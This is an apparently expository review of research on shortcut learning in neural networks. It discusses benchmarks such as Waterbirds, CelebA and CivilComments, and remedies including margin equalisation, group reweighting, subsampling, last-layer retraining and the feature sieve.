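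Du then tested a ResNet-18 on every combination of digit and photograph. When the digit was 1, the network output "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. But which of those two labels it output still depended on the photograph. It labelled 99% of dogs with the digit 1 as cats and most trucks with that digit as cars.

Overall accuracy was 49.24%, close to the 50% that a network would get if it always followed the digit first and then chose correctly between the two remaining labels. Accuracy at telling vehicles from animals was 96.83%, compared with 98.30% for a network trained on photographs alone. When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed it down, accuracy was 99.24%, and changing the photograph caused almost no errors.

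The amount of training loss that remains after a network learns the simple feature is a plausible explanation for the difference from the noisy-slab experiment. With four equally common classes, a network that knows only the digit can reduce its cross-entropy loss from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 2 (0.69), and only the photograph can reduce it further. The noisy linear feature doesn't determine which of two labels is correct on a tenth of the examples, so learning the slabs can reduce the average loss by only about 0.07. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, including the type of network and how hard the complex feature is to learn, and neither experiment isolates the effect of the remaining loss.

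Du's network learned less from the photographs than it could have. Retraining its last layer on data in which every combination occurred raised accuracy to 68.12%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%. Some of the information needed to tell, say, cats from dogs was therefore missing from the final activations or hard for a linear layer to use. During training, the network never needed the photographs to tell them apart, because the digit was enough.

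### Which features a network finds easy

Counting cuts can measure the simplicity of slabs, but not of colour or texture. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared colour, shape and texture by how well a linear probe could read them from a network before training. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and used the standard image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

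The order was the same after training. When colour and shape both determined the label, the probe decoded colour from AlexNet almost perfectly and shape much less accurately. When shape and texture both determined the label, it decoded shape more accurately than texture. In some layers, training made the less decodable feature even harder to decode, although that feature fully predicted the label.

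They also trained networks on images with one fully predictive feature and a second that matched it on 10% to 90% of the images, where 10% is chance. The fully predictive feature always became easier to decode with a probe. The second usually stayed about as easy to decode or became harder, and it became slightly easier only at 90%. This suggests that a fully predictive feature can suppress a less predictive one, although probe results alone do not show which features a network relies on.

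In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured how much a small network relied on an easy feature and a difficult one. Each input had 32 binary values. Half encoded the easy feature, which a single linear layer could read, and half encoded the difficult one, which required an XOR computation. They kept the difficult feature's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's from 50% to 100%. They trained the network on 256 examples, then tested its reliance on each feature using data where only that feature predicted the label.

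The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, yet the network relied more on the easy feature even when that one agreed only 80% of the time. If the two features make errors independently, the best rule in that case is to follow the difficult feature whenever they disagree. When the easy feature was less predictive, the network learned the difficult one from the same number of examples. When the network relied on the easy feature, even a nonlinear probe could not recover the difficult one well, so the network had probably not learned it at all. Because the difficult feature was sometimes wrong, the experiment does not test a fully predictive core feature.

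### Predictivity and availability

A feature can also be easier to use because it is larger, even if it is no simpler. Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's availability (how easily a network can extract it) separately from its predictivity (how often it gives the right label). Each input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_short · z_short · u_short + α_core · z_core · u_core,

where z_short and z_core are the values of the two features, and u_short and u_core are random directions of length 1. Increasing α_short makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity.

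They measure reliance on a scale from −1, when the output follows only the core feature, to +1, when it follows only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. They also relied more on the shortcut when it was less predictive than the core feature but sufficiently available, with a bias of 0.53 in the example shown. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and predicted the label 85% of the time, deeper networks had a larger bias.

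Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, but models with a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units were biased. This contrast depends on the core feature being noisy. The noise makes the two classes overlap, so the training loss has a single best predictor, and making the shortcut 64 times larger only makes its best weight 64 times smaller. Separable data has no such predictor, and the shortcut's size can affect even a linear model, as it did in the cow and camel task with p = 1 and B = 10.

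Hermann and colleagues support the contrast with two theorems about very wide networks, in which they approximate the ReLU case by a simpler function and assume that examples of the same class are close together. If feature i has size aᵢ and class averages at ±μᵢ, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

a_short · μ_short > a_core · μ_core.

For predictivities of 85% and 90%, this happens once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large as the core feature. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative.

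The theorem for linear networks finds no difference in sensitivity, but its measure could not have detected one. It tracks how the shape of the predictor changes when one feature's size changes. In the linear case the paper's formula changes only the predictor's overall scale, so the sensitivity to both features is zero. The predictor itself is proportional to

a_short² · μ_short · z_short + a_core² · μ_core · z_core,

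which gives more weight to the larger feature.

Size had a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture. The circle's colour was the shortcut, and the square's colour was the core feature. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it became larger relative to the square. At a size ratio of 4, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Size could be one reason networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

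### Description length and the amount of data

The experiments so far differ in the complexity of the core feature, in how often the shortcut is wrong and in the number of training examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine these into one prediction. They treat training as if it were a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and whatever information is still needed to recover the labels from the model's predictions:

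total length = L(model) + N · H(model).

Here L is the length of the model's description in bits, N is the number of training examples and H is the model's average loss per example, also in bits. A shortcut has a small L but a larger H. The core model becomes the shorter description once N exceeds

(L_core − L_short) / (H_short − H_core).

To see what this implies, suppose that the core feature is fully predictive and its model takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut's:

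| Shortcut agrees with the label | H_short − H_core | Examples needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 1,200 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 2,100 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 3,500 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 12,400 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row matches the main result from Shah and colleagues. If both features are fully predictive, the complex one never improves predictions enough to offset its added complexity.

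Marty and colleagues estimate L by training networks on increasingly large samples of data in which only one feature is informative. They add up how much worse each network predicts the next examples than the fully trained network does. A feature that a network learns from few examples therefore has a short description.

The experiments tested the theory on a coloured version of a large set of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In the first test, the digit always determined the label, and its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on small samples and on the digit when trained on larger ones. This change happened at about the predicted sample size, but it was gradual. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it considers only models that use one type of feature at a time.

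More data can also make a network less robust, by leading it to use a shortcut that would fail in a new setting. In the second test, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so that the digit could predict at most 85% of them. Colour alone was uninformative, but it determined the label exactly within each of two settings, and each image had a watermark that revealed its setting. Each setting had 50 watermark patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate sample sizes and switched to the watermark and colour at larger ones, because memorising 100 patterns is worthwhile only when there are enough examples.

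This second switch depends on the core feature being noisy. At 15% noise, the watermark saves up to 0.61 bits per example compared with the digit. Without noise it saves nothing, so the theory gives no reason to expect a network to stop using the core feature in a clean task as the data grow.

Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed sample sizes at which networks switched. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones. This is strong evidence for the theory within this family of tasks. However, L comes from training the same kind of network on each feature separately, so the theory predicts which feature a network will use from how quickly it learns each one, but doesn't explain why it learns one faster.

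In the noisy-slab experiment, the linear feature leaves one bit unexplained on a tenth of the 40,000 examples, or 4,000 bits in total. According to the theory, networks should therefore have switched to the slabs if a slab model took fewer than roughly 4,000 extra bits to describe. Shah and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so it is unclear whether their result agrees with the theory.

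### From constructed features to photographs

Constructed images make it clear that relying on a digit causes a network's errors. But the digit occupies its own pixels and, within each class, varies independently of the photograph beside it, whereas an animal and its background in an ordinary photograph share lighting and camera angle.

Du also tested less artificial shortcuts, replacing the digits with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness, each applied to particular classes of photograph. Most of these corruptions still affected which classes the network chose, but the two-step pattern was hard to see. Du cautions that the extreme hierarchy in the synthetic data may not be easy to observe in practice.

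Hermann and Lampinen found that networks relied more on shape than texture in their generated images, whereas networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classify mainly by texture. How easy a feature is to use depends on how it appears in the images, so researchers cannot tell from a ranking of features in one data set which ones will act as shortcuts in another.

Hermann and colleagues tested availability more directly on photographs. They sampled images from Waterbirds so that the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. If errors in the two cues are independent, the best classifier uses the bird to choose the label whenever the background is less than 99% predictive. A ResNet-18 did not do this, and its accuracy on images where bird and background indicated different labels fell sharply as the background became more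 predictive.

Accuracy on those images rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise, so that result alone would not show that the background was too available. Removing the background's colour is better evidence because it makes the shortcut harder to use without altering the bird.

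## Benchmarks, and what changing the training procedure does

Researchers can test the proposed explanations by keeping the data fixed and changing how they train the network. If networks rely on shortcuts because training maximises the margin, a loss that equalises margins should reduce this reliance. If they learn the core feature but give it too little weight, retraining only the last layer should be enough. Much of the evidence from such tests comes from three benchmarks, so its value depends on whether the core feature in each is fully predictive.

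### Three benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Using CUB's outlines, they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake or one of two kinds of forest. In training, 95% of each type of bird appears on the matching background:

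| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

These sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). They assign the sizes to the opposite groups, but the arrangement above matches Sagawa and colleagues' count of 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each type of bird appears on each background, so tuning on that validation set gives a method more information about minority groups than tuning on a random split of the training data would.

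A bird's species determines its label in Waterbirds, so the core feature should be fully predictive if the species labels are right. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of the species labels in CUB are wrong. Many of these errors probably confuse similar species, such as two kinds of gull, which would leave the Waterbirds label correct. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a network on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 95.5%. A standard image network can therefore classify nearly all the birds correctly from the bird alone.

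CelebA has 162,770 training portraits. About 44% show women who are not blond, 41% men who are not blond, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Gender is a weaker shortcut for hair color than the ground is for cows and camels. About 98% of the men and three quarters of the women are not blond, so a model given only a person's gender would do best by always predicting "not blond". Blond men are hard to classify partly because blond people of either gender are rare in the data.

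Puli and colleagues treat hair colour as fully predictive because it is visible in the image, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the labels as inconsistent and partly inaccurate. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people relabelled samples of the images and judged the grey-hair label wrong on 17% of the portraits marked as grey-haired and 3.8% of the others, possibly because the attribute has no clear definition. The line between blond and light brown is also vague.

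*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a version of CivilComments in which models classify comments on online articles as toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on any group.

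In CivilComments, the core feature is the comment's meaning, and readers can disagree about whether that meaning is toxic. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that some comments have ambiguous labels, so a fully predictive core feature may not exist. The CivilComments results therefore cannot show what happens when the core feature is fully predictive, and they appear below only for comparison. Nobody has shown that the core feature is fully predictive in the other two benchmarks either, but the case is strongest for Waterbirds.

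### Equalising the margins

Puli and colleagues proved that a max-margin classifier can rely more on a shortcut than on a perfect core feature. Their proposed remedy is to give every training example the same margin. Theorem 2 of their paper uses the same data model, in which each input is (B·z, y, δ), with shortcut z, label y and Gaussian noise δ. Suppose there are n training examples with d coordinates each, and d < n. If a linear classifier has the same margin b > 0 on every training example, then with probability 1 its weights are

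w = (0, b, 0, …, 0).

The classifier uses only the core feature, because equal margins impose n equations on its d weights and the weights above satisfy all of them. The random noise rules out any other solution as long as the sample contains both majority and minority examples. "With probability 1" is a slight overstatement, because a sample could contain no minority examples, and a classifier that used only the shortcut would then have equal margins too. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.9, the chance of such a sample is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

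The theorem depends on the core value having the same size on every example. In the earlier four-picture example with B = 2, the core values were ±1 for animals on their usual ground and ±4 for those on unusual ground. The max-margin weights of (0.4, 0.3) already give all four pictures a margin of 1, so equalising the margins would change nothing and the classifier would still rely on the ground. A nonlinear network could avoid this by giving easy and hard animals the same score, but a linear model cannot.

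The condition d < n also matters, because with more coordinates than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some of them rely on the shortcut. If training selects the equal-margin classifier with the smallest weights, an approximate calculation gives weights on the core and the shortcut close to those of ridge regression on these two features with λ = (d − n)/n. For n = 1,000, d = 2,000, B = 10, p = 0.9 and b = 1, the core contributes about 0.27 to the score and the shortcut about 0.58, so accuracy on new minority examples is below 50%. Puli and colleagues recognise that equal margins do not determine a unique solution in overparameterised models, so they rely on experiments for image and language networks.

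Two of the four losses they test are spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation, and σ-damping. For an example with margin m and score f(x), they are

spectral decoupling: log(1 + e^−m) + λ·f(x)²

σ-damping: log(1 + exp(−m·(1 − σ(m/T))))

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), and λ and T are constants that the researcher chooses. Unlike the logistic loss, both losses start to rise again once the margin is large enough. Since f(x)² = m² for labels of ±1, spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1 has its minimum at a margin of about 1.18. The minimum of σ-damping is at about 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the value of m·(1 − σ(m/T)) at that point, not the margin itself.)

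On the four-point data set, spectral decoupling makes the majority and minority margins equal, so the shortcut weight is zero for any p below 1. A penalty on the size of the weights leaves some weight on the shortcut. The two penalties differ because spectral decoupling penalises large scores, and the majority group has the larger scores whenever the model uses the shortcut.

In the 300-coordinate simulation, ordinary training gave less than 40% test accuracy and σ-damping gave nearly 100%. This is clearer evidence that σ-damping works than that ordinary training fails because its max-margin limit is harmful. Slow convergence would explain the result equally well, since the ordinary model was probably still far from that limit, and training with a loss that has its minimum at finite margins can get much closer to its own solution in the same time.

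### Results with and without group labels

Puli and colleagues compared the losses with ERM and Just Train Twice (JTT) on the three benchmarks. JTT trains a first model by ERM, uses it to guess which examples belong to the minority group, and gives those examples more weight when training a second model. None of the methods used group labels during training. In one set of runs, the researchers chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy, using group labels in the validation set. In the other, they had only class labels and used the average accuracy across classes.

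| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, with group labels | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| JTT, with group labels | 71.7 | 75.2 | 69.9 |
| σ-damping, with group labels | 78.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Spectral decoupling, with group labels | 80.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| ERM, without | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| JTT, without | 71.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| σ-damping, without | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
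| Spectral decoupling, without | 78.7 | 70.3 | 67.8 |

Both losses beat ERM in every comparison, as the explanation predicts. On CelebA and CivilComments, choosing settings without group labels reduces their performance less than it reduces JTT's, which falls below ERM's.

Each figure is an average of only two seeds. On Waterbirds, spectral decoupling improves on ERM by 9.7 points, and the standard deviations are 1.4 and 2.4 points, so the improvement is probably real. On CelebA with group labels, the improvement is 8.6 points, which is smaller than ERM's standard deviation of 9.4. The new losses also used different settings for different classes to allow for class imbalance. On CelebA, where blond people make up 15% of the training set, these settings could raise accuracy on blond men without reducing reliance on gender.

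ERM's score also varies greatly between papers. On Waterbirds it is 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues, 70.8% here and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues. A 2026 paper discussed below reports 81.2% for ERM with balanced classes, slightly more than spectral decoupling here. The methods are therefore comparable only within a paper, and even then the comparison depends on how well the researchers tuned ERM.

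### Tuning ERM

Puli and colleagues found that changing just the learning rate and weight decay shifted ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They also report that Idrissi and colleagues (2022), who studied data balancing, tuned these two settings until ERM performed about as well as two-stage methods such as JTT.

In the best CelebA run, the average loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and minority groups, so the two groups had similar margins. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing, much as their proposed loss functions do. In a run with a lower learning rate, the minority group had a higher loss and worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower.

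But keeping margins small is not enough. Sagawa and colleagues prevented ERM from fitting all its training examples, either by greatly increasing the weight penalty or by stopping after one pass through the data:

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard training | 60.0 | 41.1 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| ERM, one pass | 6.7 | 25.0 |
| Group DRO, standard training | 76.9 | 41.1 |
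| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO, one pass | 86.0 | 88.3 |

ERM did worse with either restriction. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training set, because keeping the average loss low meant misclassifying many minority examples. The ridge calculation on the four points gave the same result for a large shortcut. The low accuracy after one pass also fits theories in which networks learn the shortcut first.

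The two papers report different results on whether strong weight decay helps ERM, and the learning rate may explain why. Sagawa and colleagues used a very low rate, 0.00001, with their strong penalty, while the successful run in the other paper used the larger of the two rates compared there.

### Reweighting and subsampling

The table also shows why reweighting groups has such uneven effects. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses group labels to minimise the highest group loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, its solution also minimises some weighted average of the group losses, so group DRO is closely related to reweighting. On CelebA, group DRO did no better than ERM when both could fit the whole training set, but with a strong penalty it did 49 points better.

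The exponential loss makes the reason clear. Multiplying an example's loss by q gives

q·e^−m = e^−(m − ln q),

so a weight of 9 has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln 9, or about 2.2. On separable data the margins grow without limit, and a fixed shift of 2.2 eventually makes no difference to the direction of the weights. Gradient descent on a linear model therefore approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without reweighting.

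Reweighting does matter before that limit. On the four points with p = 0.9, counting each minority example nine times makes the two groups contribute equally to the loss, and the shortcut weight then stays at zero throughout training. So reweighting can remove statistical skew but not geometric skew.

Subsampling discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size. This can change the max-margin solution because it removes some of the constraints on the classifier. For example, in the version of the B = 2 task where one animal in ten is hard to recognise, the max-margin classifier relies on the ground in about 59% of samples with 1,000 majority examples and five minority ones.

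If we keep only five majority examples, the two groups are equally likely to include a hard animal. The classifier then ignores the ground in about 52% of samples, relies on it in the usual direction in 24%, and in the opposite direction in 24%. Subsampling removes the systematic bias towards the shortcut, but a classifier trained on a small sample can still rely on it by chance. Puli and colleagues also warn that models overfit more easily on the smaller data set.

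Balancing works well on these benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues quote results from Idrissi and colleagues in which ERM on equal-sized groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% on the full training sets. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so four equal groups contain at most 224 images. Discarding 95% of the data improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points, so a shortage of training images cannot be the main reason for ERM's failure. However, the network started from ImageNet weights, which already contain much of what it needs to recognise a bird.

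### Selecting examples without group labels

Balancing the groups this way requires a group label for every training image. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to find a suitable subset without group labels. Their method trains two networks only to score the examples, then trains a new one by ERM on the selected subset:

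1. The first network learns the shortcut. After each pass through the data, examples with low loss get more weight, which favours those that the shortcut classifies correctly.
2. The second network trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its output. Because the shortcut's contribution is already there, it has to learn mainly from the core feature.
3. Each example gets two scores, its average loss during training in each network. These averages stand in for a measure of memorisation that would take much longer to compute.
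4. The subset includes examples with a high loss in the first network, which probably belong to the minority group. If there is room for more, the method fills it from the remaining examples according to their loss in the second network.

On Waterbirds, ERM with balanced classes scored 81.2% on the worst group when trained on all the data and 91.9% when trained on the selected 10%. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The paper's results table lists the worst-group gain as 10.8 points, but the text gives it as 10.44 in one place and 11.33 in another.

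A random subset of the same size scored 62.2%, so the choice of examples matters. But a random subset balanced with group labels scored 92.7%, slightly more than the new method. A subset of the examples with the highest early loss scored 88.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three seeds. On Waterbirds, the method seems to work mainly by finding minority examples, and the separate score for the difficulty of the core feature seems to add little beyond balancing.

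That second score could matter more in other data. Fazla and Hashemi cite a 2025 study by Mulchandani and Kim, which found that a few training examples with a simple shortcut and a difficult core feature can make a network rely mainly on the shortcut. The same happens in the B = 2 task with one hard animal in ten. If all the minority animals are easy, removing the hard animals from the majority group changes the max-margin weights from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.25, 0), because the remaining animals no longer require a large core weight.

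### Retraining the last layer

These methods change what the whole network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues instead keep an ordinary ERM network and replace only its last layer, which computes the output as a weighted sum of the features below it. They train the new layer by logistic regression on held-out data with groups of equal size.

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
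| ERM, worst group | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Last layer retrained, worst group | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ERM, average | 98.1 | 95.3 | 92.1 |
| Last layer retrained, average | 94.2 | 91.3 | 87.2 |

The lower layers did not change, so they must already have contained the features needed to classify most minority examples. ERM had given those features too little weight relative to the background. The researchers also found that the network's output on a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The linear models in the theory likewise add the core feature's contribution to the shortcut's.

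Tests on birds against a grey background support the same interpretation:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network trained without minority examples recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet it did hardly better on ordinary test images than the network trained with a 95% correlation. Some of the errors on unusual backgrounds may therefore come from unfamiliar scenery, or from associations between birds and backgrounds that the network learned on ImageNet.

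ImageNet pretraining may also have supplied the bird features, so these results do not show that ERM on Waterbirds learned them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half held the core feature, which was another digit, an item of clothing or a photograph of a car or truck. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images.

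At 95% and 99%, a linear classifier trained on the networks' last features recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, with no minority group, the classifier still worked well for digits and clothing but not for photographs. Because the core feature is nearly fully predictive and pretraining plays no part, this is some of the best evidence that ERM can learn a core feature but underweight it.

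The size of the benchmark gains is harder to interpret because last-layer retraining uses extra data. On Waterbirds, it trains on the validation images, which the other methods use only to choose settings. The validation set has about 1,200 images, with each type of bird split evenly between backgrounds, so it should contain about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

Training a new last layer on held-out data also worked significantly better than reusing the training set. Memorisation would explain this. If a network has fitted its minority training examples using details of individual pictures, a new last layer trained on the same pictures can use those details again, whereas one trained on held-out pictures has to use features that generalise.

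In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and examined why it works. They concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A higher worst-group score therefore does not show that the new layer ignores the shortcut.

### The feature sieve

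Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, argue that the early layers of a network compute simple features first, and that these features then spread through the later layers and prevent complex ones from forming. If so, retraining the last layer cannot help much, because the core feature is missing from the layers below.

Their method attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and trains it to predict the label from that layer's features. At regular intervals it holds the auxiliary network fixed and updates the layers below to push the auxiliary network's prediction towards equal probabilities for every class, which erases the features the auxiliary network was using. The main network continues to train on the real labels, so it has to learn other predictive features. The position and depth of the auxiliary network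 control how complex a feature it can detect and erase.

On images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, the sieve made the digit harder to decode from the higher layers and the photograph easier to decode. ERM networks ignore the photograph in this task, so the result supports the idea that the digit was keeping networks from learning it. Of the three benchmarks, Tiwari and Shenoy report results only for CelebA. They give average accuracy over the groups instead of worst-group accuracy, so their results are not comparable with those above.

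The two papers' experiments agree where they overlap, although the papers seem to contradict each other. In the sieve's test, the digit and the photograph both predict every training label, so there is no minority group. This is the only case in which Kirichenko and colleagues had trouble recovering the photograph. When the digit was wrong on just 1% of the training images, they recovered the photograph almost as well as possible. A shortcut therefore seems to crowd out the other feature only when it is much simpler and has very few or no counterexamples.

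The share of counterexamples cannot be the whole explanation. In the noisy-slab experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was wrong on 5% of the training examples, yet the networks' accuracy fell to chance when that feature was shuffled. Nobody retrained the networks' last layers, so they may have learned the complex features without using them. Alternatively, seven-interval slabs may be so much harder to learn than photographs of cars and trucks that the networks memorised the exceptions before they could learn the slabs.

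Margin maximisation is easier to reconcile with last-layer retraining. Once the lower layers are fixed, the last layer is a linear classifier, and training it for long enough on separable data leads to the max-margin solution for those features. That solution can underweight a core feature that is clearly present. Equalising the margins and retraining on balanced data would both correct this, so we cannot infer the cause from the success of either method.

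Unlike the other methods, the sieve risks erasing useful features, because it erases simple features whether or not they are shortcuts. Tiwari and Shenoy note that the simple feature is sometimes the best one. They choose the sieve's strength by validation error, which gives little reason to remove a shortcut that still works in the validation set.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining affects most of the image results above, because the Waterbirds and CelebA networks usually start from ImageNet weights. The outcome then depends on two data sets, and researchers control the correlation between object and background in only one of them.

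Larger pretrained models do not necessarily separate the bird from the background. Fazla and Hashemi used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to look for similar pairs of Waterbirds images. In the examples they show, the pairs had similar backgrounds but often very different birds. CLIP's features therefore represent the background prominently, but the examples do not show how much a classifier trained on those features would rely on it.

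*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) prompts Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a large vision-language model, to classify Waterbirds images as landbirds or waterbirds while ignoring the background. This is a useful comparison for building an accurate bird classifier, but it tests something different from the ERM experiments because the prompt identifies the shortcut in advance. A network trained with ERM can learn that the background is unreliable only from the minority examples.

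The same paper's own method also needs some of this information. It trains a detector to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 images that a person labelled by hand in just over four hours. That is much less work than labelling the background of all 4,795 training images, but the researchers still had to know that the background was the problem.
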